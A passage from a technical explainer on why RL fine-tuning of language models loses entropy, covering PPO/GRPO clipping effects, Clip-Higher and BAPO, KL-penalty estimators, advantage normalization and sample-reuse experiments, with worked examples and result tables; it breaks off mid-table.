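If the clipped tokens are rare, s(y) is positive for all of them and both clipping terms are positive. The lower bound then raises entropy by preventing rare tokens from becoming rarer, while the upper bound lowers entropy by preventing them from becoming more common. Park and colleagues call these effects clip-low and clip-high. The names are easy to confuse with Clip-Higher, which weakens clip-high by raising the upper bound.

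Whether clipping positive updates raises or lowers entropy depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a policy gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. Its entropy is 0.17 and exp(−H) is 0.85, so all three rare tokens have positive excess surprise, and clipping their positive updates would lower entropy. With only two tokens, at 0.6 and 0.4, exp(−H) is 0.51. The more common token then has negative excess surprise, and it can reach the upper clipping bound at 0.72. Clipping its positive updates would raise entropy.

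Park and colleagues prove the usual signs only for prefixes where one token is dominant enough. With the usual clipping interval and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token needs a probability of at least about 98.7%. Such prefixes are common. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 63% of prefixes had a token with a probability of at least 99% before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. But these prefixes have little entropy to lose, and most of the model's entropy is probably at prefixes the theorem doesn't cover.

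The proof also assumes that the sampled token is the dominant one, then considers which other tokens would cross a bound. In a real run, a long prefix usually appears only once per batch, so clipping can affect only the sampled token there. The theorem makes the direction of the effect plausible, but experiments are needed to establish it for real training.

### Training on random rewards

Because the reference model is the optimum for random rewards at any β above zero, a systematic fall in entropy is entirely excess concentration.

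The reward term also disappears from the entropy formula, because the advantage is independent of the token and averages to zero. This leaves only the two clipping terms. To see why they don't cancel, suppose a token with a probability of about 1% appears once in a batch. Each update changes its log-probability by 0.1 times its current ratio, upward if the answer containing it won the coin toss and downward if it lost. The change is proportional to the ratio because PPO's objective multiplies the ratio by the advantage. The table gives the ratio after four updates.

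| Clipping | After a win | After a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| Upper bound only | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Lower bound only | 1.61 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Both bounds | 1.23 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The average without clipping is above 1 because the steps are large enough for gains to compound. Compared with that average, the upper bound takes away about 0.19 and the lower bound adds only about 0.03. The upper bound has more effect because 1.2 is closer to 1 than 0.8 is on a logarithmic scale, and because the updates it removes are larger, since they are multiplied by a ratio above 1.2 instead of one below 0.8. The common tokens keep the probability that the rare token would otherwise have gained.

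In their main experiment, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K prompts using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. Each answer's reward was 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin toss. They used AdamW with 16 updates per batch and left out the entropy bonus, the KL penalty, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They averaged the entropy curves over three random seeds.

With the usual clipping interval, entropy fell during training. Tightening the lower bound or loosening the upper bound raised the entropy curve, and doing the reverse lowered it. With no upper bound and the lower bound kept at 0.8, entropy rose during training. Sampling noise alone would not explain why the direction of the entropy change depends on which updates clipping removes.

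The main runs had no KL penalty, so their objective didn't favor the reference model over any other policy. The runs could therefore have drifted among equally good policies instead of missing an optimum. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with a KL coefficient of 0.001, which makes the reference model the unique optimum, and clipping still pushed entropy in the same directions. A penalty that weak restores lost probability slowly, so this result doesn't show whether a stronger one would have prevented the fall in entropy.

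**Other models and rewards.** Entropy also fell in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. The OLMo test used a narrower clipping interval, 0.9 to 1.1, because the model changed slowly. Entropy in the Qwen model also fell when rewards came from a coin with a 30% or 70% chance of success, or from a normal distribution. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one model family or one kind of random reward, although all the models in these tests were small.

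As a control, Park and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with random weights, which chooses almost evenly among all tokens. Its ratios hardly ever left the usual clipping interval, so they narrowed the interval to 0.98 to 1.02. Over 30 passes through the data, the highest and lowest entropy differed by only 0.00004 with both bounds in place, 0.00005 without the upper bound, and 0.00006 without the lower bound.

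This agrees with the formula, since every token in a uniform distribution has an excess surprise of zero. But it is a weak test of the claim that dominant tokens cause the bias. A uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, so no small update changes its entropy much. A policy that divided its probability fairly evenly among a few tokens at each prefix would be a better control, because its entropy could rise or fall.

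Another limitation of the entropy curves is that they average over the prefixes in each new batch, so entropy could fall because the model reaches more predictable prefixes, even if its distribution at each prefix stays the same. Park and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with real rewards by measuring entropy at fixed prefixes.

### Clipping with real rewards

For that experiment, Park and colleagues made one ordinary AdamW update, which clipping can't affect, to Qwen2.5-3B checkpoints from three training runs. They then copied the model, the optimizer's state and the batch, and made the second update in four ways: with no clipping, with only the lower bound, with only the upper bound, and with both. They measured the entropy of the four resulting models on the same prefixes. The data covered 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, with almost 400,000 tokens.

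Adding the upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and adding the lower bound raised it by about 0.0006. Each effect had the same direction whether or not the other bound was active. With both bounds, entropy was about 0.0009 lower than without clipping. These results are the most direct evidence that the mechanism works in a transformer with shared parameters and a standard optimizer.

An effect of 0.0009 per update is small, but if it stayed that large, 400 updates would reduce entropy by about 0.37. That is roughly the whole starting entropy that Jin and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The effect can't stay constant as entropy approaches zero, so this calculation shows only that clipping could cause a substantial part of the fall in entropy.

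Clipping adds to the fall in entropy but does not cause all of it. With real rewards, entropy in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell even after Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping bound. They attribute this to training suppressing wrong reasoning paths, which would also lower the optimum's entropy to some extent. Cui and colleagues tested the covariance theorem with one update per batch, so clipping could not act, and entropy still fell throughout.

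Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition math to test how clipping affects accuracy. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and three training runs.

| Clipping | One try | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower bound | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper bound | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper bound left single-try accuracy almost unchanged but raised the share of problems solved in 32 tries by five points. The policy trained with both bounds was therefore probably narrower than its accuracy required. The standard deviations of the two 32-try averages were 2.7 and 2.6 points, so three runs are not enough to measure the gain precisely. Removing the upper bound may also make training less reliable. On the MATH500 benchmark, the standard deviation of single-try accuracy between runs was 11 points without that bound and 2 points with the usual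 interval.

### The dispute over random-reward gains

Training with random rewards first attracted attention because it seemed to improve models. According to Park and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found clear gains on reasoning benchmarks for Qwen models but little or no gain for Llama and OLMo models. Park and colleagues argue that such training mainly reduces entropy, and that any improvement results from that reduction.

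The paper's own results complicate the argument, because entropy fell in all three model families. If Llama and OLMo models lose entropy without improving, lower entropy can't be sufficient for a higher score.

A difference between model families is still compatible with their account, because concentrating a policy helps only when it already favors the right answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 50% and two wrong answers have 25% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the correct answer's probability to 67%. If one of the wrong answers has the 50% instead, the same change lowers the correct answer's probability from 25% to 17%. The same fall in entropy would therefore help a model that usually favors correct answers and hurt one that usually favors wrong answers. Testing this explanation would require comparing each model's gain on a problem with its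 initial probability of solving it.

The dispute doesn't affect the evidence for excess concentration, because the trained policies moved away from the reference model in a consistent direction whether benchmark scores rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Clip-Higher and the tokens it keeps

Yu and colleagues introduced Clip-Higher after an ordinary GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B lost entropy quickly. In some groups, the sampled answers were nearly identical. Clip-Higher raises the upper bound on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower bound at 0.8. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 before it loses its gradient. Under the same assumptions as before, reaching a probability above 0.5 would take 16 batches instead of 22.

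DAPO doesn't loosen the lower bound, predicting that doing so would push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Park and colleagues later found that entropy falls faster without the lower bound, which agrees with this prediction.

Yu and colleagues used no KL penalty, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. They made 16 updates per batch. Clip-Higher kept entropy higher but contributed little to the final accuracy. When they added their changes one at a time, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 30% to 50%, and Clip-Higher raised it from 36% to 38%. Each change's contribution may depend on the order in which they were added.

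As evidence that clipping affects unlikely tokens, they report that the tokens above the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. This result is partly arithmetic, since a token whose probability starts above 0.83 can't exceed the bound. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made more detailed measurements in *DLER*, where they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to give shorter answers by assigning zero reward to any answer over a length limit.

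Clipping removed only about 1% of tokens in those runs. The clipped tokens had much lower probabilities than the others, and the ones above the upper bound also came from positions with higher entropy. Many were words that change the direction of an argument, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", or that mark a conclusion, such as "thus". Clipping so few tokens can still matter a great deal, because each may determine which line of reasoning the rest of the answer follows.

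*Part I* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models. With an upper bound of 1.2, clipping mostly affected connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but". With a bound of 1.28, it affected fewer tokens, mostly common words and punctuation such as "is", "the" and commas.

A token such as "Wait" can begin a useful check or a pointless repetition, so these measurements of where clipping acts don't establish that the affected lines of reasoning were correct or that the optimum would have kept them.

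### Adaptive bounds

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) adjust both bounds at every update in *BAPO* because a fixed clipping interval can suit one stage of training and not another. In runs that reuse old samples heavily, they found that entropy fell faster and training became less stable as the samples got older.

Xi and colleagues explain the loss of entropy with an "Entropy-Clip Rule", which applies the covariance formula with the advantage of every clipped token set to zero. The rule is the natural-gradient version of Park and colleagues' split, written as one term instead of three. Xi and colleagues emphasize that fixed clipping blocks updates that would raise entropy. Park and colleagues' split shows more clearly that clipping also blocks updates that would lower entropy, and that the net effect depends on which kind is larger.

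Their method also addresses an imbalance between successes and failures. Tokens with positive advantages were a minority in their runs and contributed less to the training loss. Failed answers supplied more tokens because models fail often early in training and write longer answers to hard problems.

Before each update, BAPO computes the share of the loss that comes from tokens with positive advantages. If the share is below a target, BAPO raises the upper clipping bound in small steps, which restores unlikely tokens in successful answers to the update. Once the upper bound reaches its maximum, BAPO raises the lower bound, which excludes additional unlikely tokens in failed answers from the update. It stops when the share reaches the target or the lower bound reaches its maximum.

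The second adjustment, raising the lower bound, removes some of the updates that reduce entropy most. It protects low-probability tokens in failed answers, and the tokens with the most extreme covariance scores in Cui and colleagues' data were probably of this kind.

In a preliminary test with fixed bounds, Xi and colleagues found that raising the upper bound counteracted the fall in entropy and improved performance, while loosening the lower bound made entropy fall faster and reduced performance. Both effects on entropy are in the same direction as in Park and colleagues' work. BAPO, which adapts the bounds, kept entropy stable and outperformed ordinary GRPO and Clip-Higher at several levels of sample age.

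BAPO controls the share of the loss that comes from tokens with positive advantage, not the policy's distance from the KL-regularized optimum. Two runs with the same share could differ greatly in how well they preserve the odds between correct answers.

### Whether Clip-Higher only delays collapse

Clip-Higher weakens one cause of falling entropy but leaves the reward term unchanged, so entropy will keep falling if that term is large enough. The clearest example is Park and colleagues' runs with real rewards, where entropy fell even with no upper bound, which is the most extreme form of Clip-Higher.

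Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that raising the upper bound noticeably slowed the loss of entropy, without stopping it, in Qwen3 models that had already gone through post-training. It also improved their accuracy. In the corresponding base models, it had little effect on entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. They point out that clipping affected only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens, so raising the bound could change little.

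But entropy doesn't always keep falling under Clip-Higher, so the claim that the method can only delay collapse is too general. In the *DLER* runs with Clip-Higher, entropy dropped at first and then rose. The comparison run used the same length limit without the higher bound, so the bound caused the difference between them, although the length limit may have contributed to the rise. Yu and colleagues also report that entropy rose slowly in later experiments with Clip-Higher and say that this rise helped performance.

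The lower bound also affects the outcome. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of lower and upper bounds. Entropy exploded with all three upper bounds when the lower bound was 0.9, but not when it was 0.85. A small change in the interval can therefore make the trained policy too broad instead of too narrow.

A developer could use random rewards, such as coin tosses, to choose the clipping interval with less guesswork. The reference model is the optimum under these rewards, so entropy should stay level, and the developer could adjust the bounds in short training runs until it does. Training on real rewards could still be biased, because clipping would affect different tokens and its net effect on entropy could change as the policy does. The adjustment would at least remove a loss of entropy that the developer knows doesn't come from the objective.

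## How implementations change the objective being optimized

Comparing a policy with the KL-regularized optimum assumes that the training code maximizes reward minus β · KL(π, ref), but many implementations optimize a different objective. A policy can then look too concentrated or too broad even if it has reached the optimum of the objective the code implements.

### Three estimates of the KL divergence

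Training code can't sum over all possible answers, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. Practitioners use three estimates, called k1, k2 and k3, which come from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of PPO. For an answer y drawn from the current policy,

k1 = log( π(y)/ref(y) ),

k2 = ½ · [ log( π(y)/ref(y) ) ]²,

k3 = ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log( π(y)/ref(y) ).

The table lists their values for the lopsided policy from the running example, which assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to A, B and C. The policy's true KL divergence from the reference model is 0.37.

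| Estimate | A | B | C | Average over the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.46 | −1.90 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 1.80 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 1.83 | 3.77 | 0.37 |

On average, k1 and k3 give the correct divergence. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples. k2 is wrong on average, but the error is small when the policy is close to the reference model.

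### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The code can use an estimate in two ways. PPO for RLHF usually subtracts it from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. GRPO adds k3 to the loss, and the software differentiates it along with everything else. The two methods have different gradients because the policy affects the KL divergence twice, by determining which answers appear and by setting the log-ratio of each one. For any estimate k,

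∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π(y) ].

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two terms, one from differentiating the estimate itself and one from the change in which samples the policy draws. Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the first term, and subtracting it from the reward gives only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the missing term usually matters.

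With k1 in the loss, the reference model is fixed, so ∇k1 is just ∇log π(y). Its average is

Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty therefore does nothing on average, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise. For k1 in the reward, the missing term is the one that averages to zero, so the gradient is exactly right.

With k3 in the loss, the same zero term drops out and leaves

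E[ ∇k3 ] = −Σ ref(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(ref, π).

This is the gradient of the forward KL, whose optimum is β · ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) instead of the exponential formula. (Tang and Munos call this divergence the reverse KL, so the names need checking in each paper.)

| Estimate | Average gradient in the reward | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ∇KL(π, ref) | 0 |
| k2 | neither KL gradient | ∇KL(π, ref) |
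| k3 | ∇KL(π, ref) − ∇KL(ref, π) | ∇KL(ref, π) |

A correct KL value in the training logs doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes k1 in the loss as having the right value but the wrong gradient, and k2 as having the wrong value but the right gradient. A developer who used k1 in the loss would see an accurate KL curve and a nonzero β in the settings, but the policy would train without a KL penalty. It would then look too concentrated compared with the optimum for that β.

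Putting k3 in the reward is the most harmful combination. In the lopsided policy, B has lost most of its probability and should regain it. Subtracting k1 raises B's reward, because B's k1 is negative. Subtracting k3 lowers B's reward by 1.83β and A's by only 0.14β, so B becomes even rarer. The subtracted forward KL in the table has the same effect, because it grows without limit as the policy's probability of an answer approaches zero.

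By contrast, k3 in the loss pulls lost answers back more strongly than the intended penalty. With one logit per answer, it raises B's logit at an average rate of β · ( ref(B) − π(B) ), which stays near 0.3β however rare B becomes. The intended penalty's pull fades along with B's probability, which is why it acts so late in coverage collapse. However, the stronger pull comes only from samples of B, as an occasional very large gradient. If B's probability is one in a million, most runs would never sample it.

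### Old samples and long answers

These gradients assume that the answers come from the current policy. When the code makes several updates per batch, the gradient of k1 in the loss averages to zero only for the first. On later updates, it changes each logit at a rate of β · ( π(y) − old(y) ), where old is the policy that produced the batch, so it amplifies the changes made by earlier updates. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2's gradient also becomes biased, though generally less than those of k1 and k3. It proposes an estimate with k3's value and k2's gradient.

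*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes a simple correction that multiplies the estimate by π(y)/old(y) before differentiating. This works even on the first update, when the ratio is 1, because the ratio's gradient supplies the missing term.

GRPO computes the penalty separately for each token, but an early token affects which prefixes the model reaches later, and therefore the divergence of later tokens. Tang and Munos show that token-level losses omit this effect and give at best part of the gradient for the whole answer. With k3, the token-level gradient isn't part of the gradient of a standard divergence between whole answers, because the prefixes come from the policy rather than the reference model. So the forward-KL optimum, which is exact for a single choice, is only a guide for long answers.

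### Training runs with different estimates

Tang and Munos tested the theory on problems with 100 possible answers, where they could compute every optimum. With the correct gradient, the policy got closer to the KL-regularized optimum as they used more samples per update. With k3 in the loss, the policy stopped getting closer to that optimum but kept approaching the forward-KL optimum. An evaluator who knew only β would have mistaken the remaining distance from the KL-regularized optimum for optimization error.

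When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on math problems with β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar rewards at equal KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two divergences to be almost equal. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it, the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL(π, ref), while k3 in the loss made little progress.

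In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problem set with k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss. They used fresh samples for every update and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1 and for Qwen at some values. When training was stable, accuracy was similar to training with no penalty, as expected from a penalty whose average gradient is zero. With k3 in the reward, accuracy partly or completely collapsed at every β. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance. The direction of the bias probably matters too, since this penalty makes rare answers even less likely.

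The other two configurations were stable. The correct one, k1 in the reward, gave better models than k3 in the loss, with the following average relative improvement at β = 0.05:

| Model | Math benchmarks | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

But the same β can produce a stronger penalty in one configuration than in the other. Accuracy fell in both configurations as β increased, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because its penalty was stronger. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty did best. A fairer comparison would choose the best β for each configuration or compare them at the same KL divergence.

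Shah and colleagues found that the correct configuration also had lower entropy in checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B, on both math and biology questions, while KL(ref, π) was lower with k3 in the loss. In the running example at β = 0.5, the KL-regularized optimum also has lower entropy than the forward-KL optimum (0.78 compared with 0.87). GRPO's usual mistake in the penalty may therefore make policies look broader than expected, which would hide excess concentration.

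The KL penalty can also stabilize training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic puzzle using answers from much older policies. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it at β = 0.005.

### Early experiments with low-rank adapters

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) compared these estimates before GRPO existed, in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*. They used PPO to train LLaMA 7B with low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. Only the adapters were trained, and they had 0.2% as many parameters as the model. The researchers put each penalty in the reward, with β = 0.02, and measured how often language model judges preferred the results to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

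| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| k1 | 46.7% |
| k1, with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| k2 | 47.1% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |
| None | 48.2% |

In Sun and colleagues' runs, putting k3 in the reward did not cause a collapse. Close to the reference model, its two opposing KL gradients nearly cancel, so it has almost no effect as a penalty. The runs lasted about 100 steps and used a smaller β than any of Shah and colleagues' MATH runs with fresh samples for every update. Sun and colleagues suspect that the adapters limited how far the model could move, but they lacked the hardware to test this by training all the parameters.

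AlpacaFarm, the software on which they built their code, uses the version in the second row of the table. Setting negative values of k1 to zero reduces noise, but it also changes the optimum by removing the bonus for answers that have become rarer than they were under the reference model. In the running example at β = 0.5, C has a reward of 0 and gets no bonus however rare it becomes, while A and B still get about 0.89 after their penalties. If the code applied the rule to whole answers, C's probability would fall to zero.

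The same rule can eliminate good answers when rewards are graded. Suppose two answers start equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.05. The KL-regularized optimum favors the better answer by about 7 to 1. With negative values set to zero, the better answer's penalty is at most 0.05 · log 2, or about 0.035, which is less than the 0.1 gap in reward. The policy that maximizes the implemented objective therefore never gives the other answer, so it looks collapsed even though the optimizer has worked correctly.

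### Dividing advantages by the standard deviation

GRPO changes the balance between reward and penalty in another way. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in the group, but leaves the penalty in the loss unchanged. Maximizing

E[ r(y) ]/σ − β · KL(π, ref)

with σ held fixed gives the same policy as maximizing E[ r(y) ] − βσ · KL(π, ref). The effective KL coefficient is therefore βσ.

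For a 0-or-1 reward with success rate s, σ is √( s(1 − s) ) in a large group. It is 0.5 at 50% success, 0.3 at 90% and about 0.1 at 99%. The penalty weakens as the policy improves on an easy prompt, which allows the policy to concentrate further. The penalty also weakens on very hard prompts, because σ is about 0.1 at 1% success.

Small groups limit this effect. In a group of eight, σ is at least 0.33 unless all the rewards are equal, in which case the advantages are zero. Averaging over the possible groups gives the multipliers in the last column.

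| Success rate | Effective β, large groups | Effective β, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50β | 0.54β |
| 90% | 0.30β | 0.43β |
| 99% | 0.10β | 0.38β |

The multiplier for large groups therefore overstates how much typical GRPO settings weaken the penalty on easy prompts. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, the division scales both equally, so the effective β stays the same.

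### GRPO's stationary policies

Because σ depends on the policy, the final policy has to be consistent with its own σ. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works this out for large groups, a correct KL penalty and no clipping. If each round reaches its optimum, the success rate s must eventually satisfy

s/(1 − s) = q/(1 − q) · exp( 1/( β · √( s(1 − s) + ε ) ) ),

where q is the reference model's success rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that every solution is above q when q is strictly between 0 and 1. There can be several solutions, so the final policy may depend on where training starts.

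At commonly used values of β, the formula predicts almost perfect success. With β = 0.1 and a negligible ε, almost perfect success is the only solution for any prompt that the reference model solves more than about once in 400 million tries. Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K at that β, and the average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to only 37.5%. Some of the shortfall may be a failure to generalize, but the trained policy was clearly not at the predicted stationary point.

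Vojnovic and Yun analyze the version closer to real GRPO code, which also has k3 in the loss. When only one type of answer is correct, they prove that the stationary policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − β for groups of two and 1/(1 + β²) for large groups, for any nonzero reference success rate. On prompts the reference model rarely solves, GRPO's policy can therefore be much more concentrated than the ordinary KL-regularized optimum at the same β. For example, at β = 0.1 and a reference success rate of one in a million, the bounds guarantee success rates of at least 90% and 99%, while the KL-regularized optimum succeeds only about 2% of the time.

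The next table compares the stationary policies for the running example at β = 0.5. It treats each whole answer as a single choice and assumes large groups.

| Implementation | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (the KL-regularized optimum) | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 | 0.78 |
| k3 in the loss, no division by σ | 0.581 | 0.349 | 0.070 | 0.87 |
| k3 in the loss, division by σ | 0.619 | 0.372 | 0.009 | 0.71 |
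| Correct penalty in the loss, division by σ | 0.625 | 0.375 | below 0.001 | 0.66 |
| k1 in the reward, negative values set to zero | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.66 |

For the same β, the correct entropy can range from 0.66 to 0.87 depending on the implementation. Comparing a policy's total entropy with the standard optimum could therefore produce a false finding of excess concentration or miss a real one. But the odds of A to B are 5 to 3 in every row, because each of these objectives treats equally rewarded answers alike. None of these changes to the objective can explain a trained policy with odds of 13 to 1.

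These implementation details can't explain narrowing in runs with no KL penalty, which include most of the RLVR experiments on entropy. When β is zero, the choice of KL estimate has no effect, and dividing by the reward standard deviation σ changes only how fast the policy trains on each prompt.

### The reference penalty and the limit on each update

PPO holds the policy back in two ways that are easy to confuse. The KL penalty keeps it near the initial model and determines the optimum, while ratio clipping restrains each update relative to the latest policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, replace this pair with two KL penalties of total strength β. A share α goes to the initial model, and the rest goes to the latest policy. The exact optimum of one round is

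new(y) ∝ ref(y)^α · π(y)^(1 − α) · exp( r(y)/β ),

where ref is the initial model and π is the latest policy. He and colleagues use the advantage in place of r(y), which gives the same result because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt.

Repeating this update until the policy stops changing gives ref(y) · exp( r(y)/(αβ) ), normalized. This is the KL-regularized optimum for a KL coefficient of αβ, because the penalty toward the latest policy disappears once the policy stops changing. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the policy converges to the optimum for a coefficient of 0.1, so comparing it with the optimum for 0.5 would make it look too concentrated.

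He and colleagues tested PPO with both penalties on a dialogue task, with and without ratio clipping. They used 1,000 test prompts and a language model as the judge.

| Method | Mean reward | Win rate over the initial model | Win rate over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Two penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two penalties, with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

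Both variants also earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence from the initial model, and the gap widened as the divergence grew. He et al. explain that ordinary PPO must stay near two policies that move apart, while the combined penalty lets the policy reach high-reward answers that the initial model rarely gives.

The closed form suggests a different explanation. If training starts at the initial model and every round is exact, each round's policy is a KL-regularized optimum for some β. These policies all lie on the same frontier of reward against divergence, so the second penalty can't raise that frontier or add answers the initial model never gives. PPO must therefore have been below the frontier, and the second penalty helped the optimizer get closer to it. The comparison is more evidence of optimization error in PPO, but it doesn't show whether PPO's policy was too narrow.

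Setting α to zero removes the initial model from the update, which is equivalent to resetting the reference after every round. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resets achieved a higher true reward than a lower β but equivalent scores from the learned reward model, so one could not tell from those scores that the two procedures produced different policies.

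## Experiments on learning rate, sample reuse and optimizer

Running the same code twice with one setting changed avoids differences in objective between implementations. If the data, reward and starting model are also the same, any lasting difference between the trained policies must come from that setting. The results are still easy to misread, because many settings change both how far a policy moves from the starting model and the path it takes.

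### What a larger step should change

With exact gradients and small steps, the learning rate does not affect the path the policy takes. Every result for the running example depended on training time (steps times learning rate), so doubling the rate gets the policy to the same point in half the steps. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this, though the penalty does determine where the path ends. If a run with a higher learning rate has lower entropy after 300 steps, it may just have trained further. A fair comparison matches the two runs on reward or on divergence from the reference model.

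Large steps leave this path, but they don't always produce a narrower policy than small steps do. In the running example without a penalty, a single exact gradient step with a learning rate of 20 raises the mean reward from 0.8 to 0.998 and the odds of A to B from 1.67 to 3.7. Tiny steps reach the same reward with odds of about 7.5. The large step uses only the starting probabilities, so A's growth doesn't speed up as A becomes more likely.

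Sampling noise moves the log-odds of A to B at random, and over a fixed training time the variance of this movement is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If this noise narrows policies, a smaller batch should have much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

With clipping, a higher learning rate can create a systematic bias against rare tokens that a lower one doesn't have. In the earlier coin-toss example with four updates per batch, the upper bound reduced a rare token's gain in probability after a win by more than the lower bound reduced its drop after a loss. At half that learning rate, the token's ratio would stay inside the usual clipping interval until the last update, so clipping would have no effect.

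### More updates on each batch

Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty. They split each batch of 256 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt, into one, two or four parts and made one update per part. They also varied the clipping interval in the runs with four updates per batch. The table gives the entropy at the end of training and the average accuracy on five math benchmarks. The model's entropy before training was 0.366.

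| Updates per batch | Clipping interval | Final entropy | One try | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 4 | none | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

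Across the first three rows, entropy falls by a factor of more than six, while single-try accuracy barely changes. On MATH500, training with one update per batch raised the share of problems solved in 64 tries from 95.6% to 96.8%. Training on this reward and data therefore doesn't necessarily cause the drop to 90.8% described earlier, which occurred with four updates per batch.

Part of the difference in entropy comes from training further. Jin and colleagues found that the policy earned more reward on the training problems with four updates per batch instead of one. A KL-regularized optimum with higher training reward would usually have lower entropy too. Jin and colleagues plot entropy and training reward side by side but do not compare the runs at equal training reward. Test scores are an imperfect substitute for training reward in that comparison, because they come from the checkpoint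 that did best on AIME 2025, while the entropy values come from the end of training.

The runs with different clipping intervals are harder to explain by distance alone. With one update per batch, clipping has no effect, so the intervals 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.8 to 1.28 should give the same run apart from noise. With more updates, entropy falls faster under the first interval and rises faster under the second. If extra updates only moved the policy further along a single path, the direction of the entropy change couldn't depend on the interval. Removing clipping from the run with four updates closed about half of the entropy gap between it and the run with one update. The other half may come from training further, stale samples or fewer prompts per update.

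The pattern was less consistent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Going from one update per batch to four lowered its final entropy from 0.136 to 0.038 and its single-try accuracy from 26.0% to 21.4%. Lower entropy without higher accuracy on the test problems suggests excess concentration. But the share of problems solved in 64 tries rose from 53.7% to 57.4%, even though entropy fell.

### Separating stale samples from extra updates

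Dividing a batch into more parts, as Jin and colleagues did, increases the number of updates, reduces the number of prompts in each, and makes the later updates use older samples. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes runs that separate these three changes. The runs start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already writes long chains of reasoning, and use 16 answers per prompt with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In the table, a round means generating one batch and training on it.

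| Prompts per round | Prompts per update | Updates per round | Uses of each answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 | Gradual decline |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 | No early collapse |
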